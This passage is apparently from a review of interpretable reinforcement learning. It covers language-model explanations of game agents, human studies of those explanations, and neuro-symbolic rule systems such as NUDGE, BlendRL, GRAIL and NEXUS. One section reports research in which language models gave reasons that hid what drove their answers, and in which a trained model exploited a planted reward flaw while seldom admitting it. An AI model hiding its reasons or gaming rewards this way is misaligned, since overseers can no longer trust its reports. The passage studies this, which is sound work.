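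Luo and colleagues also found a reasoning error. GPT-4 concluded that the agent was less likely to move up when its paddle was already rising. That followed from one intermediate quantity in the formula, but another also depended on the paddle, and its effect was hard to determine. The researchers commented on only a few examples and left measuring how often the explanations were right to future work.

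### Explaining an agent from a record of what it did

INSIGHT can explain only agents it has trained. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, start from a record of situations and actions, which can be collected from any agent. They fit a decision tree to this record. To explain an action, they follow the tree from its root to the action it predicts for that situation. They then turn this *decision path* into text and ask GPT-4 why the agent acted as it did.

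The test task is a simulated search and rescue in a grid of 20 rooms. A medic heals victims, and an engineer clears rubble that may hide them. Suppose the medic moves east, and every question on the path is about whether some room has been explored. GPT-4 then explains that the medic is moving closer to an unexplored room and seems to put exploration first. The prompt includes two hints: a fact missing from the path may not matter to the agent, and the agent may be acting badly. Without the second hint, GPT-4 might explain every move as if it had a good reason.

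*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the method on agents with three known strategies. One explored every room before helping anybody, one helped victims and cleared rubble on sight, and one walked a fixed route and ignored both. Because the strategies were known, a person could mark each explanation right or wrong. The results cover 20 explanations for each type of situation. The most telling situations were those where the exploring agent and the helping agent would make the same move. When the agent was the explorer, GPT-4 named its strategy correctly 90% of the time if given the decision path. When GPT-4 was instead given examples of the agent's past moves, or no information about its behaviour, it was never right.

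GPT-4 had treated rescue agents as if they always rescue people as soon as they can. For the agent on the fixed route, it identified the strategy 80% of the time when given the path, 5% when given examples and 0% when given neither. The failures all followed the same pattern, in which a language model with little evidence describes what a sensible agent would do. Its explanations are therefore least reliable for agents that do something else, which are the agents people most need explained.

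GPT-4 still made errors when given the path. When the explorer was heading for a room several steps away, GPT-4 recognised that the agent was exploring but named the right destination only 25% of the time. Its predictions of the agent's next move were mostly 80 to 95% correct, but only 40% correct when a helping agent was about to reach its goal. A path holds only the facts that mattered for the current action, and these are of little use for predicting what the agent will do after it reaches its goal.

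A language model could also predict moves correctly but explain them wrongly. For the agent on the fixed route, GPT-4 used the north and south movement in the examples to predict 65% of the next moves, but it never gave the right reason for those moves.

A language model is said to *hallucinate* when it presents a false statement as fact. When GPT-4 was given decision paths, the hallucination rate in its explanations was between 0 and 15%, depending on the strategy and the situation, compared with 12 to 60% when it had no information about the agent's behaviour. Giving it examples of past moves sometimes led to more hallucination than giving it no information, apparently because it was more cautious when it had less information.

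### Asking the explanation questions

Because a language model writes the explanation, people can ask it follow-up questions. In one published conversation, a user asks why the medic ignored a victim in a nearby room. GPT-4 replies that either the victim was missing from the observation or the medic had not taken the victim into account when deciding, which could be a flaw in the medic.

Zhang and colleagues gave ten people five minutes to question GPT-4 about each of several moves. The participants found the conversation helpful mainly when the agent surprised them by exploring. When the agent helped victims as soon as it saw them, they thought the first explanation was enough. They had made the same assumption as GPT-4 about what a rescue agent would do. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of people watching agents learn, likewise warns that observers may credit an agent with goals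 it does not have. A person who shares the language model's expectations is therefore unlikely to notice when both are wrong.

GPT-4 also answers hypothetical questions without testing them, which a fluent conversation can hide. If a user asks what the medic would have done had the rubble been elsewhere, GPT-4 infers an answer from the path and the earlier explanation instead of moving the rubble and running the agent. Running the agent would give better evidence, and it is usually easy to do in a simulator.

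### The words, the tree and the policy

An explanation from INSIGHT can fail because its words do not match the formula. A reader who knows enough algebra can check for this, since the formula itself determines the agent's actions. If GPT-4 writes that the agent follows the ball, the reader can look up the ball's coefficients in the formula.

An explanation from a decision path can fail in the same way, or because the tree does not match the agent. The tree may choose the right actions for different reasons than the agent does, as with the Pong tree that never received the opponent's position. Low hallucination rates do not rule this out, since they show only that GPT-4 added little that was untrue.

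A tree can also fail to copy the agent's actions. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, fitted ordinary trees to the recorded moves of their best agents. On cart-pole the agent scored 500 and the tree 66. In a moon-landing game the agent scored 98 and the tree −281. Zhang and colleagues later refitted their tree over several rounds, as VIPER does, which should give a better copy than a single fit. But refitting requires running the agent in new situations, so a stored record of its past moves is not enough.

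The two failures need different tests. To compare the words with the tree, one can give somebody only the words and see whether they can work out the tree's answer. To compare the tree with the agent, one has to test the agent itself. If the path includes a check for rubble in the next room, one can remove the rubble and see whether the agent still makes the same move. If it does, in this situation and others like it, the tree probably contains a pattern that the agent does not use.

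In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, a follow-up that also covers Pacman and another grid game, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) accept that their explanations may not describe the real decision process. They argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, since people explain pets and one another with rough mental models and plan well enough with them. This is a fair defence when someone only needs to work alongside a robot and guess where it will go next. It is weaker when someone is checking whether the agent has learned a shortcut, because the behaviour then looks right even though the reason for it is wrong.

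### Whether people understand the agent or only like the explanation

Many studies ask people whether they find explanations clear or helpful. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. For each policy, participants worked out what the agent would do in five situations, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow." They rated the tree and the rules higher than the network and finished faster with them.

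The task tested simulatability directly, but the paper reports only the ratings and times, not how many predictions were correct. The comparison favored the network in one respect, because the researchers had simplified its weights to make the arithmetic manageable. When participants later saw the full network, they said they would have given up. Participants found the tree easy to follow in cart-pole, which was also the easiest case for a readable policy. The tree scored 499.5 out of 500 there, but in the moon-landing game, turning the trained model into a readable tree cut its score from 98 to −88.

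Zhang and colleagues' first studies measured which explanations people preferred. In one, 32 people compared pairs of explanations for ten moves. They preferred GPT-4's text to a mechanical translation of the decision path, but did not prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's. A larger study, with 40 people and 1,106 answers, had the same results. Its participants also preferred explanations based on decision paths to those based on examples. About half of the example-based explanations contained a hallucination, yet people liked these about as much as the rest, even though they could see what the agent did next and so had a chance to notice mistakes.

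The 2025 study measured understanding more directly. Its 29 participants watched an agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Explanations based on decision paths multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 compared with no explanation. Someone who would be right half the time without an explanation would be right about 80% of the time with one. The researchers found no significant difference in prediction accuracy between these explanations and a human expert's.

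In the same study, asking people which explanations they liked was a poor substitute for testing how well they could predict the agent. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times higher with path explanations than with explanations based on examples. Together with the earlier ratio, this implies that the explanations based on examples left people worse at predicting the agent than no explanation. Yet when participants compared the two kinds side by side, they showed no significant preference. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation as much or more even though it did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of some other agent.

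Participants also could not reliably tell which explanations contained hallucinations, even though the researchers had asked them to mark false statements. So a warning to "check the explanation for errors" would give users little protection. The study was small and its participants were university students, but a more hurried or less educated group would probably not do much better.

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of an agent's whole strategy instead of explanations of single moves. The system turns the agent's observations and actions into sentences, collects them over 50 games, has GPT-4 Turbo write several summaries, and picks a representative one. In the main study, 192 people compared these summaries with videos of an agent's most important moments. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One had learned to do this efficiently,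 one could see only a small area around itself, and one moved at random.

Of the participants, 75.5% preferred the text. But when they had to pick out the right agent from three short clips, those who had read a summary and those who had watched a highlight video did about equally well, and both groups did better than guessing. With the agent that could see only a small area, people who had read the text were more confident in their choice, though not significantly more accurate. Reading a paragraph can also be quicker than watching a video.

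The summaries were fairly accurate as descriptions. Experts watched two minutes of each agent's play and wrote their own summaries. On average, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts supported 84% of the points in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, with partial matches counting half. Every expert rejected, for example, the claim that an agent often "checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". This claim is about what the agent attends to, which neither the experts nor the language model could observe directly.

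One participant praised GPT-4 Turbo's summary because the agent in the video seemed to turn at random and "the summary explains why". GPT-4 Turbo had no more access to the reason than the participant did, but it had been given a longer record and could describe a pattern in it, such as turning at obstacles. Such a description can be useful, but it doesn't show which part of the observation caused the turn.

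### When the agent explains itself

If the agent is itself a language model, it can write down its reasons before or after it acts, without a fitted tree or a second model. But these reasons are also text that the model has learned to produce, and the calculation that produced the choice may have depended on something else. Researchers can test this by changing one detail of the input. If the answer changes and the stated reasons don't include that detail, the explanation has left out a cause.

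Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran such a test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

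Later models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better but still performed poorly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. They also trained a model in settings where a planted flaw let it earn reward for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, and in most of the settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of its answers.

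These experiments tested models that are now several generations old, on single questions instead of long tasks with many actions, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents. Anyone who can rerun an agent can still use the method by changing one detail of the agent's situation, such as the order in which a booking site lists flights, and comparing the agent's choices with the reasons it gives.

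## Whether a rule's concepts mean what their names say

An agent that plays Kangaroo might follow the rule "go right if the player is left of a ladder". This rule explains a move only if left_of means what the reader takes it to mean. If the agent has learned the grounding of left_of, the predicate may be true when the player is not left of a ladder. The rule is then still readable, but it misleads the reader about why the agent moved.

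The names in a rule are little evidence of what its concepts mean. NUDGE, the system that Delfosse and colleagues tried on GetOut, also learned rules for 3Fishes, a game in which the player's fish must eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. The researchers labelled one rule "up to eat", but it applies when the other fish is bigger than the player. A reader can't tell from the rule whether the label is wrong, the two fish are printed in the wrong order, or the function behind "bigger than" computes the reverse.

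### Rules with degrees of truth

In NUDGE, every predicate has a *valuation function*, which turns the properties of objects into a degree of truth between 0 and 1. To combine conditions with "and", NUDGE multiplies their degrees. Take two rules for Kangaroo:

- Go up if the player is on a ladder and on the same floor as that ladder.
- Go right if the player is left of a ladder and on the same floor as that ladder.

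Suppose that "same floor" is true to degree 0.9, "on ladder" to degree 0.3 and "left of" to degree 0.8. The score for "right" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the score for "up" is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If these are the only two actions, the probability of going right is

exp(0.72) / (exp(0.72) + exp(0.27)) ≈ 0.61.

Each rule also has a learned weight that multiplies its score, which this example sets to 1. If there are several ladders, the agent computes a score xᵢ for each and combines them with a smooth version of "or",

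γ log Σ exp(xᵢ/γ),

which is close to the largest score when γ is small. With γ = 0.01 and scores of 0.72, 0.10 and 0.05, the result is 0.72.

In ordinary logic, a statement is either true or false, so a small change to a weight usually doesn't change the result. *Differentiable* logic instead uses products and smooth maxima, which change gradually, so reinforcement learning can adjust the weights as it does a neural network's.

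The numbers above come from *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024). The paper's printed example gives the degree 0.8 to "right of" instead of "left of", which contradicts its rule. This error doesn't change the result, because the calculation doesn't depend on the predicates' names.

NUDGE uses a trained neural network to find its rules. It starts from simple rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the candidates whose action probabilities best match the network's. It then learns the weights from reward.

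BlendRL adds a second policy, a neural network that sees the screen, and mixes the two:

π = β π_neural + (1 − β) π_logic.

The number β, between 0 and 1, also comes from rules. In Kangaroo, one rule gives more weight to the network when a monkey is close by, and another gives more weight to the logic when nothing is around the player. The language model GPT-4o wrote all these rules from English instructions. In Seaquest, BlendRL scored 4,204, compared with 837 for a network alone and 64 for NUDGE with the same rules. The network alone shot sharks but never refilled its oxygen, and the rules had no way to shoot. When β is close to 1, however, the network chooses the move and the readable rules do not explain it.

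Shindo and colleagues report that GPT-4o also wrote the valuation functions, and they print some of the code. The printed function for "close by" applies 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) to the distance d between two objects. This is 0.5 when the objects coincide and above 0.99 when they are five pixels apart, so the score for closeness rises as a monkey moves away. The function for whether the submarine in Seaquest has a full load of six divers returns 0.54 when it has none. Later maps of BlendRL's "close by" in Kangaroo look sensible, so the printed code is probably not exactly what ran. Either way, someone who reads only closeby(Player, Monkey) would not notice the problem.

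An explanation in English does not help with this, just as it did not help with INSIGHT's misplaced paddle. BlendRL can give a language model a list of observed facts, such as "player is on left of ladder1", but the model cannot check whether the valuation function got them right.

### Why reward does not fix the meaning

The same word can need a different grounding in each game. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is a reason to go right only if the player is on the same floor as the ladder. In Seaquest, a diver can be at any depth. In Skiing, the player's position matters relative to flags further down the slope.

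In *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), the agent therefore learns its valuation functions. Each is a small neural network with two inputs, the horizontal and vertical offsets between the player and the other object, as fractions of the screen's width and height. It has about 2,300 adjustable numbers, so it is no easier to read than other networks. But because it has only two inputs, one can plot its output for every position of the player and see the whole function on a map.

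GRAIL grew out of a master's thesis by Rößler (2025), *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, which explains why reward alone is a poor way to teach concepts. If the player climbs a ladder and earns a reward, training should make "up" more likely in that situation. The rule for "up" needs "on ladder" to be true of at least one of the three ladders, so training can raise the value for the ladder under the player or for one two floors above. The smooth "or" worsens the problem by passing nearly all of each adjustment to whichever ladder already has the highest value.

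Other situations can rule out wrong meanings for a concept. If the player is at the same offset from a ladder at another time and climbing does not work, that offset cannot mean "on ladder". Kangaroo offers few such contrasts because its ladders never move. In three training runs using reward alone, Rößler found versions of "on ladder" that picked out the wrong ladder, such as one two floors above the player, or one on the next floor up at the other side of the screen. These agents still reached the joey from the upper floor, and one also reached it from the middle floor. In Seaquest, where the submarine moves freely and the number of divers varies, training on reward alone produced mostly sensible concepts.

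*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) introduces the wider problem of *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a system gets the right answers from symbols that have the wrong meanings. A shortcut of this kind is harder to spot than the one in the Pong tree because the rule here names the right relation. In the Pong tree, a reader could see that the rule named the opponent's paddle when it should have named the ball.

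### A penalty for drifting from a language model's version

GRAIL addresses this by asking a language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, to write a version of each concept as a short Python function. Shindo and colleagues describe these functions as generic, but the prompts in Rößler's thesis specify the rules of the game, the sizes of the objects and the purpose of the concept, such as going right to reach the ladder. The language model is therefore partly describing when it is useful to go right, which may differ from when the player is on the left.

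During training, GRAIL compares the learned function v with the language model's function g on a grid of 49 × 49 offsets. The *concept alignment loss* is the average, over all grid points and concepts, of

−g log v − (1 − g) log(1 − v).

At a point where g is 0.9, this is 0.33 if v is also 0.9, and 1.47 if v is 0.2. The total loss at training step t out of T is

L = L_BlendRL + (1 − γ_CA t/T) c L_CA,

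where L_BlendRL is the loss that BlendRL minimises to earn reward, L_CA is the alignment loss, c sets its strength and γ_CA sets how quickly it fades. With c = 0.3 and γ_CA = 1, the alignment loss has a weight of 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end.

If c is too small, the agent may settle on the wrong ladder, and if it is too large, the agent is stuck with a definition that does not suit the game. With a constant penalty in Kangaroo, Rößler found that concepts were misplaced at c = 0.1 and below, and that the agent copied Claude's version too closely at c = 1. Fading the penalty made the choice of c less important. In both cases, the agent's success rose as its concepts moved away from the language model's. The language model's version seems to help mainly by pointing the agent to the right ladder early on, after which reward determines the details.

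### Results without enemies

The agent cannot tell which rules are useful until it knows what their concepts mean, and it learns the concepts only through the rules. The researchers therefore trained in two stages. In the first, they removed all enemies, switched off the neural policy, fixed the rule weights and gave reward only for reaching the joey or rescuing six divers. The average scores over three training runs were:

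| Source of the valuation functions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None (a neural network plays) | 1,045 | 453 |
| BlendRL's own functions | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

GRAIL matched BlendRL's functions. Shindo and colleagues now describe those functions as the work of human experts, although the BlendRL paper credits GPT-4o. Kangaroo required both reward and a language model, while in Seaquest, reward alone did about as well as GRAIL. In Skiing, where scores closer to zero are better, GRAIL with Claude scored −5,021, better than Claude's unchanged functions at −5,388. GRAIL with GPT-4o scored −5,253, slightly worse than GPT-4o's unchanged functions at −5,171.

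The maps show how the concepts changed. For "left of ladder" in Kangaroo, GPT-4o's version covered the full width of a floor but too little of its height. Claude's covered nearly the full height but stopped a short way from the ladder. GRAIL's version became a horizontal band that fits the floor. In Skiing, GRAIL with Claude learned a diagonal region above and to the left of the flag on the screen. This makes sense because a skier has to steer before reaching the flag.

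In the Seaquest maps with Claude's guidance, "left of diver" generally had lower values than "right of diver", and "higher than diver" had lower values than "deeper than diver". When the submarine was between two divers, it therefore tended to go for the one on the left or above. Rößler thinks this decisiveness helped the agent, which completed 23.6 rescues per game, compared with 20.5 for BlendRL's functions. The difference may be chance, since the standard deviation across runs was 4.1. Rößler had fixed the rule weights so that no action would have a hidden priority, but the concepts introduced one. The value of "left of diver" reflects a preference as well as a position, which a reader would be unlikely to guess.

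Some of GRAIL's concepts were wrong. "Left of ladder" was sometimes true of a ladder on another floor, and "on ladder" was sometimes true mainly near the top floor, whichever ladder it referred to. Shindo and colleagues say that these errors typically happened when c was too low, and suspect that the large reward at the top caused the second one.

### Where reward and the goal came apart

In the second stage, the researchers put the enemies back. They kept the concepts from the first stage fixed and trained the neural policy and the rules for β, including concepts such as "close by monkey". Reaching the joey or rescuing six divers now earned 20 points in training, and any other reward earned 1. The table shows the average score in each game and how often the agent achieved the goal per game.

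| Agent | Kangaroo score | Joey reached | Seaquest score | Six divers rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0 |
| BlendRL | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest score (though with a standard deviation of 4,615) but reached the joey less than a quarter as often as BlendRL. According to Rößler, the agents waited at the far right of the screen and punched monkeys climbing down. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest score but completed no rescues, while the GRAIL agents completed about one per game and scored much less.

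Shindo and colleagues credit the learned concepts for the rescues in Seaquest, but Rößler's thesis gives a reason to doubt this. In both games, training had reduced the weights of most rules that give control to the logic policy to almost nothing, and Rößler considers the logic policy's contribution to the results rather insignificant. If so, most of the moves came from the neural network, and the learned concept "left of diver" had little effect on them. BlendRL was also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the concepts.

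The concepts that set β had changed as well. In Kangaroo, "close by monkey" became true even for monkeys one floor above, which kept the network in control while the player waited for the next one. In practice it meant something like "let the network play". In Seaquest, Shindo and colleagues see the learned "close by enemy" as a sensible adaptation, because enemies enter from the sides and move horizontally. Rößler sees it as a concept that covers almost the whole screen and so gives the network control even when enemies are far away. People can therefore disagree about whether a function's name fits even when a map shows exactly what the function computes.

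### Whether a human reader would agree

GRAIL provides two kinds of evidence about meaning: the maps and the distance from the language model's version. The distance is a weak measure of what people mean. GPT-4o and Claude drew noticeably different regions for "left of ladder", so a concept close to one may be far from the other, and at most one of them can match what a given reader has in mind. The best agents' concepts also moved away from both. The distance is an average that weights every offset on the grid equally, including many that never occur in play, so a function could differ from the language model's where the difference is harmless and agree with it where the language model is wrong.

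The maps are better evidence, but Shindo and colleagues judged them by eye, and the published ones come from the best-performing run. They say that the other runs looked similar and that people intuitively adapt "left of" to each game. If so, a reader might accept the diagonal region in Skiing without being told about it, but they did not ask any readers.

One could fairly easily test whether a relation means what its name says by showing people frames from the game with one ladder marked, asking whether the player is left of it, and comparing their answers with the function's. The comparison should count misses and false alarms separately, because some relations, such as being on a ladder, are rarely true. It should also report how often people agree with one another, since no function can be expected to do better than that.

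A second test would be to show people the rules and a frame and ask what the agent will do next, as Zhang and colleagues did with their explanations. If the names are misleading, people's predictions should fail in situations where the function differs from the ordinary meaning of its name. The neural policy would have to be off or nearly off, because otherwise a wrong prediction might have nothing to do with the concepts.

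A third test, which needs no people, is to move the ladders. If "on ladder" means "on the ladder two floors above", the concept should fail when they move. A version of Kangaroo with relocated ladders already exists from the work on BlendRL, and running GRAIL's logic policy on it would show whether the concept fits the game in general or only one layout.

If people and the function disagree in a consistent way, the easiest fix may be to rename the concept. For example, "left of the flag and uphill from it" describes the Skiing concept better than left_of_flag. Renaming would not help an agent that looks for its ladder two floors up, because in that case the function itself has to change.

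## Rules written by a language model that choose between neural skills

NUDGE's policy for Seaquest has 16 rules because it has to choose individual moves, such as turning left to aim at a shark. In NEXUS, a system by Emunds and colleagues, the rules decide only whether the agent should next try to fight, rescue divers or surface. For each of these, a separate neural network, called a *skill*, chooses the moves. The part that chooses between skills is called the *meta-policy*. A language model wrote the first version of its rules and of the rewards that train the skills.

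### From a game manual to skills

The researchers gave GPT-4o the game's original manual and a list of the quantities the agent would observe, such as the positions of the player and the monkeys. They asked it to propose three or four essential skills, with a simple reward function for each, and then to write a function that picks a skill at every step of the game.

For skill n, a network estimates Qₙ(s, a), the total reward of that skill's own kind to expect after action a in state s. In its simplest form, training moves this estimate towards

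rₙ + γ max Qₙ(s′, a′),

where rₙ is the skill's reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The formula works whichever skill chose action a. If the submarine picks up a diver while the fighting network is in control, the rescue network learns from that too, so all the skills can train on the same games.

NEXUS has three versions. In the neural version, another network learns from the game's score how valuable each skill is in each state, and the agent uses the most valuable one. In the symbolic version, fixed rules pick the skill. In the mixed version, rules produce a list of allowed skills and the network picks from that list.

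### What people changed in the generated code

GPT-4o's code contained clear mistakes. Its rules for Kangaroo read the positions of apples from a field that did not exist. They also treated a monkey as dangerous only at a distance of 1 or less, whereas the final code uses thresholds of 35 and 50 pixels. In Seaquest, GPT-4o rewarded the agent whenever the number of enemies fell, which also happens when a shark swims off the screen. It calculated the number of divers on board as six minus the number of divers in the observation, so an observation with no divers would apparently count as a full load.

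Other changes were matters of judgement. GPT-4o proposed a separate skill for avoiding obstacles in Seaquest and gave it top priority. The researchers dropped that skill and changed the fighting reward to penalise losing a life. In Crafter, a game about gathering resources, making tools and staying alive, GPT-4o put eating, drinking and sleeping ahead of combat, and the researchers reversed the order. They also wrote Crafter's rewards and all the rules of the mixed version by hand.

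Emunds and colleagues list 14 components. They changed the meaning of ten, wrote two themselves, made only technical changes to one, and left one unchanged except for renaming the skills. The results therefore apply to rules that experts had corrected, and show little about what GPT-4o could do alone. Newer models would probably avoid the coding mistakes, but someone would still have to check whether the order of priorities is right, which is possible because the code is readable.

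### One moment in Seaquest

The final symbolic rules for Seaquest, in plain words and in order, are:

1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has a full load of divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close by, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Suppose the oxygen level is 50, the submarine carries two divers, a shark is 30 pixels away and another diver is within reach. The first rule does not apply, because oxygen counts as low only below 10 and the load is not full. The second rule applies, because an enemy within 40 pixels counts as close by, so the agent fights. If the shark were 45 pixels away, the agent would go to pick up the diver. If oxygen were at 9, it would surface wherever the shark was.

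The mixed version always allows fighting. It allows rescuing if a diver is available, and surfacing if oxygen is low or the load is full. In the example, it allows both fighting and rescuing, and the network chooses between them. Emunds and colleagues show two such moments, one in which the agent fights and one in which it rescues. They suggest that it fought because the diver was "likely" near the enemy, but they have to guess because the rules don't show why the network made that choice.

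These rules also differ in meaning from the symbolic ones, because low oxygen now permits surfacing but does not require it. The mixed agent surfaced in about 70% of the steps in which it was allowed to, so someone who expected it to surface whenever its oxygen was low or its load was full would be wrong in about 30% of those steps.

The agent used its rescue skill in about 20% of all steps, which was 30% of the steps in which the rules allowed it. The rules must therefore have allowed rescuing in about two-thirds of all steps. Since they always allow fighting too, they settled the choice alone in at most about a third of steps, and the network chose in the rest. When the researchers replaced the network's choices with random picks from the allowed skills, performance dropped clearly, especially in Seaquest.

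Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that NEXUS explains why the agent selects a skill and what the skill's training rewarded, but not how the skill carries out its task. A skill's name may not fully describe what its training rewarded. The network called "fight enemies" earned +1 when the score rose and −1 when the agent lost a life, so it may spend much of its time dodging.

### Scores, goals and missing enemies

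The researchers trained each version six times on Seaquest, Kangaroo and Crafter. They also trained ordinary neural agents, such as PPO and PQN, that received the same objects. For the two Atari games, they measured progress on the goal in the manual as well as the score. They also tested the agents on versions of these two games without threats. "Floors" is the share of Kangaroo's floors that the agent reached. It can exceed 100%, presumably because an agent that finishes the level goes on to the next.

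| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers | Divers, no threats | Kangaroo score | Floors | Floors, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 550 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 1,889 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1,030 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 86% | 72% |
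| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1,522 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 1,956 | 102% | 118% |

NEXUS made more progress on both goals than PPO and PQN, partly because its rewards took divers and floors into account, while the other two learned only from the score. To test whether the extra rewards were enough, the researchers gave them to a single PQN network in three ways, one of which used the symbolic rules to decide which reward counted at each step. All three agents did much worse than NEXUS. They learned one skill, such as surfacing, and failed to combine it with the others. Using separate networks for each skill therefore seems to matter a great deal.

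NEXUS did not beat the older rule-based agents. BlendRL averaged higher on both goals, though its Seaquest results varied widely, and NUDGE got further in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute the older agents' results in the simplified games to extensive hand-written logic. They see a trade-off among manual work, readability at the level of goals, and performance. The manual work is hard to compare because Shindo and colleagues reported that GPT-4o wrote BlendRL's rules, while people corrected most of what it wrote for NEXUS.

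The number of divers picked up is also an imperfect measure of the goal. In games without enemies, the neural version of NEXUS still picked up 6.7 divers per game but scored zero. Seaquest gives points for divers only when the submarine brings a full load to the surface, so the neural version apparently never did this.

Emunds and colleagues attribute the robustness of NEXUS to its rules switching off skills that have become unnecessary. In Seaquest, this explanation fits the symbolic version but not the mixed one. Without enemies, the symbolic version's second rule never applies, so it goes for a diver whenever one is available, and it collected more than three times as many divers as before. The mixed version's rules always allow fighting. Its network had learned when fighting is worthwhile and may have kept choosing to fight when there were no enemies, which would explain why this version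 gained much less.

In Kangaroo, removing the threats reduced the symbolic version's progress from 84% of the floors to 52%. Its rules should still have sent it upwards when there was no fruit to collect, so the likely cause is a skill network that had never been trained on a level without monkeys. Reading the meta-policy would not reveal this problem. In Crafter, where the researchers removed the need to drink, all three versions did as well as before or better.

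All these agents got exact object positions from the game. When the researchers made 10% of detections fail and added position errors of about 3 pixels during testing only, every agent did much worse in Seaquest but, surprisingly, better in Kangaroo. Agents that had also trained with these errors lost little performance in either game.

### Counting rules and checks

Emunds and colleagues ran no user study. Instead they counted the rules, the predicates in them, and the average number of checks needed for a decision:

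| Seaquest policy | Rules | Predicates | Checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The third measure is the *average decision path length*,

(C₁ + C₂ + … + C_K) / K,

where K is the number of ways to reach a decision and C_k is the number of checks on the k-th way. The four symbolic rules take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, which gives 3.

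The researchers counted checks differently for the two systems. For NEXUS, they stopped counting once a condition had determined the action, so low oxygen triggers surfacing after one check. For NUDGE, they counted every predicate in every failed rule, although a rule fails as soon as one predicate is false. If each failed rule counted as a single check, NUDGE's average would be 10.4, and the gap would shrink from about eightfold to about 3.5-fold.

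However, NUDGE scores every rule before it acts. Reproducing its decision exactly would therefore require working through all 46 predicates, and for several enemies and divers, and neither 23.56 nor 10.4 measures that work.

*Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced path length to train neural networks that a small decision tree can approximate. It averaged path length over real inputs, so common decisions counted for more, whereas Emunds and colleagues gave every path equal weight. The choice of weighting makes little difference to the symbolic rules. If the agent surfaced in a tenth of its steps, roughly how often the mixed version was allowed to, the average over its steps would be between 2.8 and 3.8 checks.

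A more serious problem is that the rule counts cover different amounts of each agent. NUDGE's 16 rules choose the individual moves. Two cover surfacing, ten cover aiming, firing and evading, and four cover reaching divers. Grouped under those three headings, they would also have a short top level, with rules under each heading. In NEXUS, the same headings cover neural networks, each with three layers of 64 units and therefore more than 8,000 weights. However, the agent that NUDGE's rules fully explain plays poorly, scoring only 47 points in Seaquest.

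The mixed version shows the problem most clearly. It has the best figure in the table, 2.5 checks, because the count excludes the network that makes most of its choices. Emunds and colleagues consider it harder to interpret than the symbolic version.

### What slows readers down

They also argue that three or four predicates fit easily within human working memory, which a classic estimate puts at about seven items. One source they cite for this is *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which timed 367 participants, after exclusions, as they applied invented rules about the food or medicine that aliens need. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds to the time taken to answer correctly, and each extra line added about one second. Repeating a term had no significant effect on time.

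By that standard, the count of 46 predicates overstates the burden of reading NUDGE's policy, because only 20 of them are different. NEXUS, with four, would still be easier to read. But people in the experiment were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when each line spelled it out. NEXUS keeps its rules short by using names such as "enemy close by". Accepting that name saves the reader time, but looking up its 40-pixel threshold may cancel the saving. Familiar words may be easier than the concepts in the experiment, which participants had to look up to answer correctly. None of these differences had a significant effect on accuracy, so the study is mainly evidence about effort.

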